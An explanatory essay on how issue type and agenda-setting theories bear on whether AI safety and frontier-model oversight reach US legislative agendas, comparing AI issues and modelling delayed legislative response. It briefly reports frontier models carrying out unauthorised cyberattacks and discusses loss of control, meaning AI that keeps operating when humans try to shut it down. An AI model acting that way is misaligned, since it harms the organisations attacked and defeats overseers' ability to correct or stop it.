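# How issue type shapes whether AI safety reaches political agendas

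## What a political agenda is, and which AI issues compete for a place on it

In political science, an agenda is the set of problems that a public or a government is attending to at a given time. Governments act on far fewer problems than they could, so political scientists separately study the stage before any decision, when people in power begin to take a problem seriously. AI safety is a fairly new contender for this attention. Researchers, advocacy groups and even the heads of AI companies have pressed the US Congress and other legislatures to supervise the firms that build the most powerful AI systems. Much of the harm they warn about has not happened yet, whereas voters can already see what they pay for electricity on their bills. A long-standing idea in agenda research is that such differences between types of issue help determine which problems get attention.

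### Scarce attention

The textbook chapter *Agenda-setting*, on the European Union, starts from the fact that nobody can attend to everything at once, so every issue policy-makers take up leaves others waiting. In the US Congress, a bill dies if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. Members of the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025) introduced 16,554 bills and joint resolutions (a joint resolution works much like a bill). This total combines the yearly tables in the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) and *Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026). The last law in the National Archives' *118th Congress* list is number 274, which makes about one law for every sixty bills.

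Most bills stop in committees, the groups of members who examine bills on one subject before the full chamber sees them. Going by the same two tables, committees sent on about 1,400 of their own chamber's bills and joint resolutions, or one in twelve. The full chamber's time is also short. The House sat for 582 hours in 2025, according to the Congressional Record's *Interim Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026), and its members introduced 7,061 bills and joint resolutions. Divided equally, that time would give each one just under five minutes and leave none for bills from the Senate. Committee time has not kept up with the number of bills. Based on figures in Brookings (2024), senators introduced 44% more bills in 2021–2022 than in 2011–2012, while Senate committees held slightly fewer hearings and business meetings (1,470, down from 1,577).

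The one-in-sixty rate is low even for Congress, since that Congress passed the fewest laws since at least the 1980s, according to Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024). The rate also counts all laws equally, though they differ enormously in size. The 2023 list includes both an increase in the debt ceiling and the naming of a veterans' clinic in Indian River, Michigan. Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows?* (2024) pointed out that Congress passes fewer bills than it did in the 1950s, but longer ones. Long bills can include unrelated measures, so an AI issue can become law without a separate bill. In November 2026, for example, legislators were trying to attach limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

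The share of bills that become law also depends on when it is measured, because much of a Congress's output arrives in the lame-duck session, the period between an election and the swearing-in of new members. Adding the figures in the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026) to those in the table for 2025 gives 103 laws from 15,983 bills and joint resolutions for the 119th Congress by 31 August 2026, or 0.6%. The 118th Congress had only 106 laws in late October 2024 and added another 168 in the weeks that followed.

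Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, did not expect that late rush to help AI legislation. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the November elections and probably in the lame-duck session as well. He thought his own bill, which would require AI companies to keep a "kill switch", might be an exception. He planned to ask for unanimous consent, which takes almost no floor time but fails if a single senator objects.

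A chamber can pass a bill without the usual wait when its members want it enough. In March 2023, the Senate passed a bill to declassify intelligence on the origins of COVID-19 on the same day a senator introduced it, and the president signed it nineteen days later, according to the bill histories in the Congressional Record.

### The public agenda and the formal agenda

*Agenda Building as a Comparative Political Process* (Roger Cobb, Jennie-Keith Ross and Marc Ross, 1976) distinguishes the public agenda from the formal agenda, and later work still uses this distinction. The public agenda consists of issues that have gained wide public interest and visibility. The formal agenda consists of issues that decision makers have accepted for serious consideration. Legislators introduce many bills only to please a group of constituents or to have something to cite at the next election, and the paper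 excludes these from the formal agenda. This is a demanding standard, since few bills get past a committee.

An issue can be on the formal agenda without being on the public one. Obesity reached the EU's formal agenda in 2005, when the European Commission put it in its annual work programme and then published a discussion paper. According to *Agenda-setting*, health officials and experts did this largely among themselves, without much public attention. It is at least as easy to imagine an issue that is on the public agenda but not the formal one. In a September 2026 poll, 64% of Americans thought that AI had been developing "too fast", according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). That result doesn't show how much AI matters to those people compared with rent or health care, or whether a committee has taken the subject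 up.

A country also has more than one formal agenda. Each chamber and committee has its own, as does each state in a federal country. By 1 July 2026, US states had enacted 109 AI laws and 28 data centre laws that year, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026). At the same time, some federal lawmakers were trying to limit what states could do.

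Between a worried public and a statute there are four stages, and evidence about one of them is often poor evidence about the next.

1. Public concern: many people have heard of the problem and want something done.
2. Introduction: a legislator files a bill, which takes one willing member and proves little more than that.
3. Serious consideration: committees or party leaders spend scarce time on the issue, through hearings, votes or real bargaining over a text, and so place it on the formal agenda.
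4. Enactment: the proposal becomes law, alone or inside a larger bill.

AI bills have reached different points on this path. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban "superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. A bill on energy permits and data centre costs got further. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's overview, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Take It Down Act, which targets intimate images shared without the subject's consent, has been law since 2025.

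Serious consideration is the hardest stage for outsiders to observe. A hearing can be held just for show, and the COVID-19 bill went through the Senate without a committee report. Reaching the formal agenda doesn't guarantee adoption either, which is why Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* treats adoption as a separate puzzle. Most bills fail. Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill* counted 145 AI bills in the 119th Congress by about February 2026, of which one had passed. The count is rough, but the ratio is close to the one for bills in general, so an AI bill's failure is weak evidence that legislators object to its subject.

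### AI safety and frontier oversight

AI safety, in the narrower sense, is the effort to keep AI systems from causing severe harm, whether through misuse or through behavior nobody intended. Politicians sometimes use the term for anything that protects users, especially children, which makes polls and bill titles hard to interpret. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, distinguishes the two. He would leave children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, as reported by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

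The catastrophic risks come mainly from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A model at the frontier this year will be ordinary in a few years. According to the Associated Press, today's frontier models solve complex problems in many steps without help, write some of their own internal code, and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks.

Loss of control is the worry that people could become unable to steer, correct or shut down an AI system. A break-in that engineers notice and stop is a limited failure of control, while in a full loss of control nobody can stop it. The Sanders–Casar bill covers part of this by including in its definition of superintelligence the ability to keep operating even if a human tries to shut the system down.

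People disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that he saw a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". His estimate was not specific to loss of control. President Trump regards the AI industry as critical to global competition and has bristled at measures that might hinder it.

Frontier oversight means legal duties on the developers of frontier models. A good example is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in June 2026. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill would require developers to report incidents involving their AI, submit to independent audits and keep assessing their models for safety. The Secretary of Commerce could also issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk",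 even if the company uses the model only internally.

Other proposals require less or give the powers to someone else. Fiefia's Utah bill would require companies to publish their safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents, while Kennedy would leave control of the switch to the companies. Most federal plans also raise the issue of preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Fiefia objected to a three-year preemption clause in one federal proposal, arguing that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

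Frontier oversight is easy to confuse with prohibition and with voluntary commitments. Sanders and Casar want to ban the release of superintelligence, and to pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. Trump and the heads of several large technology companies signed an accord in September 2026 that relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external auditors, which companies can abandon without breaking the law.

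### The AI issues that compete with it

Frontier oversight has to share legislators' time with the budget, with defence, and with at least seven other disputes about AI.

- Data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, use a great deal of electricity, and members of both parties want to keep households from paying for it through higher bills.
- Many workers fear that AI will take their jobs, and Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a fund for retraining and for employers who keep staff on.
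- Parents and legislators worry about what chatbots say to children, and the White House's legislative framework of March 2026 asked Congress to protect children.
- Deepfakes are AI-made images, audio or video that imitate real people, and sexual imagery was the biggest target of state AI bills in 2025, with 53 bills on intimate images and child abuse material according to the news site PYMNTS.
- Writers, artists and publishers object to AI companies' use of their work without permission, and the TRAIN Act in The Fashion Law's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker* would let copyright owners find out whether a developer had trained a model on it.
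- The chip export dispute is about whether American companies may sell advanced AI processors to China, which could use them to build up its own AI and its military.
- Automated systems that screen job applicants, tenants or borrowers can discriminate against some groups, a concern that falls under civil liberties and consumer protection in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

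These issues overlap. Cybersecurity belongs partly to frontier oversight, since the FRONTIER Act would make developers report cyber incidents, and partly to an older field with its own experts and bills. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan in November 2026, built his campaign on opposition to local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development. Some legislators also have proposals on several issues. Besides his fund for workers, Warner has proposals on data centre disclosure and AI model testing, and he cannot push all of them equally hard.

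Sources differ on which AI issues are the main ones. The Associated Press summarises the White House framework as a call to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI, a list that does not include catastrophic risk. Crowell & Moring, writing after Democrats had won both chambers of the next Congress, listed frontier model safety among the likely priorities, along with data centres, cybersecurity, workers' welfare, civil rights and national security. Congress will not have time to consider all of these seriously.

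The stakes of an AI issue, whether it concerns electricity bills or runaway machines, are not enough to predict whether it will reach the political agenda. Chip exports are an example. Their strategic stakes were already clear in December 2025, when the Trump administration agreed to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The push for tighter limits gained support in November 2026, after a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Lau and colleagues report that the Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader of the House then both backed adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. The type of issue was the same as before, but the scandal was new, and the restrictions could be added to a bill that Congress was due to finish by the end of the year.

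Organisation might matter as much. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write and advance AI bills, while some incoming committee leaders have reportedly lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their committees' jurisdiction. *Agenda-setting* sorts the factors that bring an issue onto the EU's agenda into framing, institutional structures and timing. It does not list issue type separately, although issue type may limit which frames people find believable. Does issue type decide whether AI safety gets serious consideration, or do events, organisation and timing?

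## What makes an issue tangible or symbolic, and where AI safety falls

Political scientists have sorted issues into types since at least the 1960s but have never agreed on a single set. Much of the trouble comes from the word "intangible", which some writers use for disputes over honour or identity, where no money or land is at stake. The word could also describe a disaster that would kill many people but has not happened yet. An advocate who wants a committee's time faces different problems in the two cases, so it matters which one AI safety resembles.

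### Tangible stakes in disputes between states

An early version of the distinction comes from the study of foreign policy. Alexandrova's *Explaining political attention allocation with the help of issue character* credits it to the international relations scholar James Rosenau, who in 1966 asked whether the values in dispute are tangible and whether the means of pursuing them are. Land is a tangible value, while the respect of other governments is not. Troops and payments are tangible means, while persuasion is not. Rosenau expected politics to differ across the four possible combinations of values and means.

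AI policies differ in whether their values and means are tangible. Limits on chip exports withhold physical goods to protect military strength, so both the value and the means are tangible. The voluntary accord of September 2026 concerns harms that could be just as material, but it relies mainly on promises.

Vasquez (1983) tested the scheme in *The Tangibility of Issues and Global Conflict*, using five propositions drawn from Rosenau about when states cooperate and when they fight. Tangibility was a strong predictor when combined with how many actors were involved, how costly the resources they used were, how often and how long they had contended, and whether the issue was linked to others. This result supports a much weaker claim than "tangible issues behave differently".

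A more basic objection is that many issues are tangible and intangible at once. Hensel, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Bones of Contention*, use territory as their main example. A strip of land may hold oil or command a harbour and also be part of a nation's identity. They therefore rate each issue twice, once for tangible values and once for intangible ones. Their tangible values are security, survival (food, water and shelter) and wealth. Their intangible values are culture or identity, equality or justice, independence, and status. Issues that rate high on both should matter most to states, those high on one should matter moderately, and those low on both, such as a complaint about a single company's subsidies, should matter little.

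Catastrophic AI risk looks tangible on this list, since a catastrophe would threaten security and perhaps survival. Losing control of AI would also affect independence, which Hensel and colleagues describe as the ability to make and carry out one's own policies. By their reasoning, AI safety could belong with territory among the issues that matter most. But they rate an issue "high" when it has important value for a country's leaders or for a large part of its population. The rating therefore already includes how much people care, so we can't use it to predict whether they will come to care about a new issue.

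Their results help show how much issue type explains. They compared disputes between states over land, sea zones and cross-border rivers, and scored each dispute from 0 to 12 on features that make a claim valuable, such as resources or a strategic location. The yearly chance of a military clash rose from about 1% for the least valuable claims to about 5% for the most valuable, for all three types. Issue type made less difference. Clashes were rarer over sea zones than over land, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included each dispute's recent history. Attempts at peaceful settlement were more common over rivers than over land, the opposite of what the ranking would suggest. One military dispute in the previous year raised the risk of another from 2.1% to 5%.

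These findings concern states with rival claims, so they may not apply to committees with crowded agendas. The 12-point score also doesn't separate tangible from intangible value (for territory, it counts both resources and ethnic or religious ties). Still, the details of a dispute and recent events in it predicted more than its type did, which suggests that broad types have limited predictive value.

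Later researchers have not agreed on a better way to classify issues. Potter (1980), in *Issue area and foreign policy analysis*, found little agreement even on whether to sort issues by their content or by the process they set off, and the schemes in use at the time ranged from three categories to 66. Jackson, Owsiak and colleagues (2022), in *Getting to the Root of the Issue(s)*, argued that existing schemes still leave out prominent issues or group unlike ones together, and that theory has stagnated as a result.

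### Why tangible issues should win

In domestic politics, the usual argument that tangible issues have an advantage starts with voters, who experience them directly. Someone whose electricity bill has gone up knows it without reading the news. In *The Variable Nature of News Media Influence* (1978), Harold Zucker called issues that people meet in daily life obtrusive, and argued that news coverage has little effect on how much people worry about them. When he compared American television coverage with opinion polls, coverage seemed to drive public concern about pollution, drug abuse and energy, but not about unemployment, crime or the cost of living. So an unobtrusive issue needs somebody to publicise it before it can reach the public agenda, whereas an obtrusive one doesn't.

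Stuart Soroka refined this in *Agenda-Setting Dynamics in Canada* (2002), which divides issues by what puts them on the agenda. Prominent issues, such as inflation and unemployment, affect many people directly, and real conditions drive attention to them. Sensational issues, which for Soroka include AIDS and the environment, affect few people directly but come with dramatic events that the media can report. Governmental issues, such as the national debt, get attention mainly because politicians raise them. AI safety could become a sensational or governmental issue, but it seems unlikely to become prominent in Soroka's sense before many people have been seriously harmed.

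Tangible issues also tend to be easier to measure. In a passage that Alexandrova quotes, the agenda-setting scholars Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones describe decision makers as watching an incomplete "basket" of indicators. The unemployment rate, for example, comes out every month, and a sharp rise makes news. Catastrophic AI risk has no comparable indicator for legislators to track from month to month, and experts' estimates of its probability differ enormously.

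Issues also differ in who organises around them. James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated on a few people or spread over many. Frontier oversight would concentrate costs on a handful of large developers and spread benefits over everyone. Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics because such a policy usually needs a determined advocate. The few who would bear the costs have strong reason to lobby against it, while the many who would gain hardly notice. A data centre's noise, land use and power demand, by contrast, affect people in one district, who share a representative and can meet in person. William Lawrence's House campaign in Michigan drew on local opposition of this kind.

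Wilson's scheme fits AI imperfectly because some heads of AI companies, which would pay the costs of regulation, have themselves asked for oversight. They may, however, want a different law from the one safety advocates want.

Theodore Lowi, whose typology Rosenau built on, made a related argument about types of policy. *Foreign Policy as an Issue Area* (1969) summarises his view that people form expectations about what they will gain or lose from a type of policy, and that those expectations shape the politics around it. It describes distributive policies as ones that can be broken into small pieces and handed out separately. Regulatory policies force a more direct choice about who gains and who loses, and redistributive policies force that choice for whole classes of people. A grant programme for AI research is distributive, because members can each secure some of the money for their constituents.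 Frontier oversight is regulatory. Warner's proposed fund for workers might be redistributive, depending on who pays for it. All three are tangible, so on Lowi's account tangible issues can differ a good deal in how easily they advance.

Alexandrova analysed the European Council, where the heads of the EU's national governments meet, and found two dimensions underlying how it divides its attention among issues over time. The more important one separates the core business of government, such as foreign affairs and the economy as a whole, from everything else. The other separates economic from non-economic issues. It became more important when the Council's members leaned left and when government deficits grew, and as it did, various issues outside the core received more attention. An economic angle can therefore help a subject that leaders would normally neglect.

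But Alexandrova also treats the character of an issue as partly a political choice, because leaders decide which aspects to stress, within the limits of their institution and circumstances. If so, issue type is partly a result of agenda-setting as well as a cause of it, which makes any correlation between "economic" issues and attention hard to interpret. AI safety could join the core business of government if leaders came to treat it as a matter of defence, even if the underlying risk stayed the same.

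### Why symbolic issues often get in anyway

An issue can get a lot of political attention even when little is materially at stake, as flag burning did in the United States in 1989. That June, the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution protects flag burning as a form of expression. By the end of October, Congress had passed a law against it, which the Court struck down the following year. Hardly anyone had lost money or been hurt by flag burning, but the issue was easy to understand, and few members of Congress wanted to explain a vote against protecting the flag.

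Joseph Gusfield's *Symbolic Crusade* (1963), a study of the American temperance movement, is the classic account of symbolic politics. Campaigners against alcohol were also defending the standing of native-born, largely Protestant Americans at a time when immigrants and cities were gaining influence. A law that declared drinking wrong would honour people who abstained, even where the police did little to enforce it. The movement won a constitutional amendment, which is about as far as an issue can get in the United States. Alcohol also did material harm, so temperance is another issue that was both tangible and symbolic.

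Murray Edelman's *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) uses "symbolic" in a different sense, to describe a government's response to an issue whose stakes may be tangible. Edelman argued that regulatory laws often reassure the general public while organised groups get the material benefits. A legislature could similarly hold a well-publicised hearing on AI safety or praise a voluntary accord, leaving the public feeling that someone is in charge without changing how companies develop frontier models. An observer who counted hearings would still conclude that AI safety had reached the political agenda.

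The best-known argument for the appeal of symbolic issues comes from *The Two Faces of Issue Voting* (Carmines and Stimson, 1980), which divides issues into "easy" and "hard". Easy issues are symbolic, concern the goals of policy and can be answered from the gut, while hard issues are technical and concern the means. Carmines and Stimson found that people who voted on easy issues were no more sophisticated than people who did not vote on issues at all, although political scientists had generally assumed that issue voters were better educated and better informed. An easy issue can therefore reach a far larger share of the electorate. In research on legislatures, Christopher Mooney and other scholars of morality policy similarly argue that disputes over first principles, such as abortion or the death penalty, demand little technical knowledge, so almost anyone can join in and politicians pay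 close attention.

This is a serious problem for the view that tangible issues win, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Carmines and Stimson also require an easy issue to have been on the political agenda for a long time. Their theory can use that familiarity to explain why racial desegregation moved so many voters in 1972, after decades of argument, but not to explain how a new issue such as AI safety gets onto the agenda.

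Easiness may not be fixed. Cizmar (2011), in *"Easy Issues" in American Politics*, argues that political argument makes issues easy, within limits, and opens with the fight over the gold standard in 1896. Monetary policy is highly technical, but William Jennings Bryan told the Democratic convention that the supporters of gold would "crucify mankind upon a cross of gold", and the dispute helped to realign the parties. Farmers could follow it without knowing monetary theory because crop prices had fallen for years, they could not pay their debts, and they could see how a larger money supply would help them.

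The gold standard was an issue of substance as well as rhetoric, because Bryan's language persuaded people who were already suffering tangible hardship. An issue can therefore be both "easy" and "tangible". It can be easy because it touches identity or because people feel it in their own finances.

Symbolism mattered more in a foreign policy debate of 1947, when the Truman administration wanted Congress to help Greece and Turkey. *The Role of Issues in Global Co-operation and Conflict* (Vasquez and Mansbach, 1984) recounts that George Marshall, the Secretary of State, gave congressional leaders a dry briefing that left them unpersuaded. Dean Acheson then won them over by describing a world divided between irreconcilable ideologies, with comparisons to Rome and Carthage. Both men were arguing for the same aid to the same two countries. Vasquez and Mansbach call stakes "transcendent" when the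 argument becomes a moral struggle that may be the last battle between good and evil. They expected such stakes to produce the most conflict but had not yet tested this. Warnings about human extinction could easily take on this quality, which might win attention but also make a compromise on audit rules harder to reach.

In *Participation in American Politics* (1972), Roger Cobb and Charles Elder expected an issue to spread to a wider public more readily when it is loosely defined, matters to a large part of society, will stay relevant for a long time, is not technical, and has no clear precedent. Surprisingly, AI safety meets most of these conditions. Politicians already use the term loosely enough to include chatbots and children, its possible effects reach everyone, and few people would say the subject is about to go away. The obvious exception is that frontier models are technical. Zucker's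 distinction implies that the public will hardly notice AI safety unless the media take it up, whereas Cobb and Elder's list suggests that the issue could reach a large public. Both concern public attention, however, and are of little help in predicting what a committee will attend to.

The same AI risk can also reach a legislator as an easy issue or a hard one, depending on the proposal. "Ban superintelligence" and "require a kill switch" are easy because anyone can grasp them in a few seconds, though building a switch that works may be very hard. The independent audits and continuing safety assessments that the FRONTIER Act would require are harder because they are about means and take some explaining. The easy proposals have not obviously done better so far, as the Sanders–Casar ban is one of hundreds of bills with sponsors.

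People who agree on the goal of AI safety can still disagree about specific policies. In *Issue*, Waldherr distinguishes valence issues, where nearly everyone wants the same outcome but disagrees about how to achieve it, from position issues, where people want different outcomes. Preventing an AI catastrophe is a valence issue because almost nobody wants one. Whether Congress should let officials halt a company's work on a model is much closer to a position issue, because some people put the speed of development first.

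### Three meanings of "intangible"

The typologies disagree partly because "intangible" covers three separate properties, and an issue can have any one of them without the others.

An issue can be non-material, which is what Rosenau and Hensel et al. mean by intangible values. The dispute over flag burning, for example, was about respect and national identity, and nobody's income depended on the result. It was not hypothetical, though, because people were burning flags and everyone knew who they were.

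An issue can also concern something people have not yet experienced. A large asteroid strike would have material effects, but no living voter has been through one. Zucker's unobtrusive issues partly overlap with this group, but they also include problems such as pollution and drug abuse, which in the 1970s directly affected some people and were remote for most.

Finally, a harm can be hard to attribute to a cause. A worker who loses a job feels it at once, but may never learn whether the employer replaced the job with software, moved it abroad or ran short of money. Without a known cause, legislators don't know whom to regulate. Electricity bills, the standard example of a tangible AI issue, have the same problem. A household sees the total, which also depends on fuel prices, the weather and grid maintenance. Working out how much of the bill is due to data centres takes an expert, and experts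 may disagree.

Catastrophic AI risk has material stakes, including deaths, ruined infrastructure and a lost war, so AI safety should not be classed with issues like the flag as a values concern for the financially secure. But people have had little experience of such harm that they could clearly attribute to AI. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, and the warnings rest on arguments and tests that few legislators can assess for themselves.

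"Mostly" is needed because frontier models have already carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, so the organisations they attacked have experienced a small part of the problem. These attacks can be attributed when a developer discloses that its own model was responsible. Without that disclosure, attribution could be very difficult, since the victim might not be able to tell whether the intruder was a person, an AI system, or a person using one. Even a well-documented attack is only indirect evidence of the larger danger. To see it as evidence, someone has to accept that a contained break-in today makes a full loss of control more likely later, and a sceptic can reasonably reply that engineers noticed the break-in and stopped it.

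People in the 1950s saw the danger of nuclear war as tangible, even though no two superpowers have ever fought one. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what a single bomb did to a city, and it was clear who had dropped it. People had to imagine more of what they had already seen, whereas AI safety advocates are asking legislators to imagine something of which they have seen, at most, a very mild version.

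### Five AI issues compared

The table below illustrates how five AI issues rate on features that the typologies treat as important. The ratings are rough judgements, and many could reasonably be a step higher or lower.

| AI issue | Material stakes | Present visibility | Identifiable victims | Local concentration | Simplicity of remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and electricity bills | High | High | Medium | High | Medium |
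| Job losses to AI | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Sexual deepfakes | Low | High | High | Low | High |
| Chip exports to China | High | Medium | Low | Low | High |
| Catastrophic risk from frontier models | High | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Sexual deepfakes rate low on material stakes because they mainly injure dignity and privacy, although some victims also lose work. Chip exports rate low on identifiable victims because no one can name a person harmed by a particular sale. The remedy for catastrophic risk is rated medium as a compromise, because a ban is simple to state but a system of audits is not.

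Material stakes barely distinguish these issues, since four of the five rate high. The exception, sexual deepfakes, is the one on which Congress has passed a law, the Take It Down Act. Sexual deepfakes have identifiable victims, and the remedy, taking the picture down, is easy to explain. This case counts against the claim that tangible issues win if "tangible" refers to money and physical harm. It fits the claim better if "tangible" means that people can see the harm and say who suffered it.

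Counting each "high" as two points and each "medium" as one gives data centres eight points, deepfakes six, chip exports five, job losses four and catastrophic risk three. This ranking is close to how far the corresponding bills had got by November 2026, except that deepfakes were ahead of data centres. But the match is very weak evidence, because anyone who fills in the table at the end of 2026 already knows which bills have moved and will tend to rate the issues accordingly. A fair test would need ratings made before the outcomes were known, and many more than five issues. Weighting the columns equally is also arbitrary. Without the column for local concentration, for example, data centres and deepfakes tie at six.

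The table is more useful for asking what could change. An AI incident with known victims might raise catastrophic risk from low to medium on both visibility and victims, tying it with chip exports at five points. Research on focusing events, the sudden and widely noticed harms that draw attention to a problem, addresses whether harmful events have that effect and for how long. Local concentration is much less likely to change, because a risk that threatens everyone gives no district a special reason to complain.

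## How issues get onto agendas: the main theories and what they predict for AI safety

Most theories of agenda-setting predict that a serious incident would not be enough to get frontier AI oversight onto a committee's schedule, though it might make catastrophic risk easier to see. In these theories, whether somebody has a proposal ready, where advocates take it, and how well their opponents have organised matter at least as much as how visible the risk is. Issue type usually matters only because it affects one of these three factors. The main exception is Anthony Downs's account of how the public gets bored with problems, in which the nature of a problem helps determine how long attention lasts.

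### Three streams and a short window

John Kingdon based one of the most widely used theories of agenda-setting on interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three "streams" of activity, each moving at its own pace.

- In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem that government should deal with.
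- In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, and the ones that look workable survive.
- In the politics stream, elections, interest groups and the national mood make a government more or less willing to act.

When all three are favourable at once, a policy window opens, usually briefly. A "policy entrepreneur", meaning an advocate who puts time and reputation into a proposal, then has to persuade people in power that the proposal addresses the problem. Kingdon drew partly on an earlier "garbage can" model of organisations, in which people often have a favourite solution before they find a problem for it.

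*Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019) explains that Kingdon thought officials notice a problem either when an indicator changes, such as the crime rate, or when a focusing event occurs. He counted symbols and policy makers' personal experiences as focusing events, along with disasters. One of his symbols was the CAT scanner, which came to represent expensive medicine because people already had a vague sense that costs were out of control. Many Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so a fairly minor AI incident could become a symbol in the same way.

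Specialists need a long time to work out a proposal, and policy windows close quickly, so the bills that advance after an AI incident should mostly be ones written before it. The FRONTIER Act, which dates from June 2026, would already be written when any later incident occurred. If Congress passed over the existing bills and took up an idea that nobody had worked on before, that would be evidence against Kingdon's theory.

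A proposal may need two windows to become law. Brookings describes a version of the theory by Herweg and colleagues (2015), in which the first window produces a proposal and the second produces a decision. The second depends more on party numbers and vetoes. Øvald (2024) argues instead that the first window produces only a commitment to act. If so, a congressional leader who promises action on AI after an incident still has most of the bargaining ahead.

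Issue type has no independent role in Kingdon's theory. An intangible problem with a good indicator and a workable remedy could reach the agenda as easily as a tangible one. Nobody can see the ozone layer thinning, but in 1985 British scientists published measurements of a large seasonal hole over Antarctica. Two years later, after talks that had begun before the discovery, governments agreed to limit the chemicals responsible. AI safety has lacked an indicator this clear. Schiff's *Looking through a policy window* applied the three streams to 63 US federal documents on AI strategy from 2016 to 2020, and found very little about events or indicators that pointed to social and ethical concerns. Those documents predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what officials notice now.

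### Policy monopolies and the choice of venue

Kingdon's theory has trouble explaining why policy on some subjects hardly changes for decades, even though relevant events keep happening. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's explanation, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), is that a small group of officials, companies and experts can hold a "policy monopoly", controlling both how people understand an issue and which institutions deal with it. *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner 2005) gives pesticides and civilian nuclear power as examples. As long as the accepted aims were bigger harvests and scientific progress, the people in charge could treat environmental warnings as irrelevant.

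Critics can break a monopoly by changing how people see the issue or by taking it to a different institution. An advocate who loses in a congressional committee can try another committee, a court or a state legislature, which political scientists call venue shopping. A success in one place attracts newcomers, who bring more criticism and make the next success easier. Policy therefore tends to stay the same for a long time and then change quickly, a pattern that Baumgartner and Jones call punctuated equilibrium.

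AI policy is probably too new to have a monopoly as settled as the one in nuclear power. But leaders who see AI mainly as a race with China have a reason to treat safety warnings as a distraction. This account predicts that advocates will do better in venues where fewer people think that way, perhaps some state legislatures or the European Union, and that their opponents will try to close those venues. Federal preemption could close the state legislatures to them. The account would look wrong if frontier oversight advanced mostly in the institutions that care most about the race.

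### Why a steady warning can produce a sudden response

Jones and Baumgartner later traced these sudden changes to the way governments handle information. People in Washington have far more information than they can use, and legislators neglect whatever lies outside their usual indicators until they can no longer ignore it. Before journalists published photographs of prisoner abuse at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, for example, policy makers had plenty of information suggesting a problem there but treated it as irrelevant.

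Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, simulated a government that responds weakly, or not at all, to signals below a threshold. Whatever it doesn't respond to is added to the next signal. In a much simpler version with invented numbers, warnings about a danger are worth one point in the first year, two in the second, three in the third and so on. Legislators ignore them until the backlog passes 20 points, then respond to all of it at once.

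| Year | New warnings | Backlog if legislators trust the source | Backlog if they count it at half value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 21 (response) | 10.5 |
| 7 | 7 | | 14 |
| 8 | 8 | | 18 |
| 9 | 9 | | 22.5 (response) |

With a trusted source, attention stays at zero for five years and then jumps to 21 points in year six, although that year's new warnings are only one point stronger than the previous year's. If the signal is noisier, perhaps because experts disagree or earlier alarms were false, and legislators count it at half its value, the jump comes three years later.

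Discounting causes the delay, whereas noise alone can move the jump earlier or later. In the first case, a false alarm worth six points in year five would bring the response forward to that year, while a falsely reassuring report worth minus two points would delay it until year seven. An event can also change how much legislators trust what they have already heard. If an incident in year seven convinced them that the noisy source had been right all along, they would count its reports at full value again, and the backlog would rise from 10.5 points to 28 in a single year.

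AI safety looks more like the noisy case, so the model predicts a long period in which warnings get stronger and legislators do little, followed by a rise in attention much steeper than any change in the evidence. If attention instead rose gradually in step with the evidence, that would count against the model. Hearings should respond earlier and more smoothly than laws, because they are easier to arrange. *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* (True, Jones and Baumgartner) compares different kinds of government output and finds that the obstacles institutions add explain most of how abruptly each kind changes.

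Jones and Baumgartner found good evidence for the general pattern in yearly changes to US budget categories from 1947 to 2003, which included far more tiny changes and far more enormous ones than a bell curve would produce. Their second simulation showed how selective attention could cause this. They generated 10,000 values for each of five imaginary indicators and combined them into weighted totals. With equal weights, the totals came close to a bell curve, but when one indicator got 80% of the weight, extreme totals became much more common. A government that focuses on one indicator can therefore change policy abruptly even when overall conditions change smoothly.
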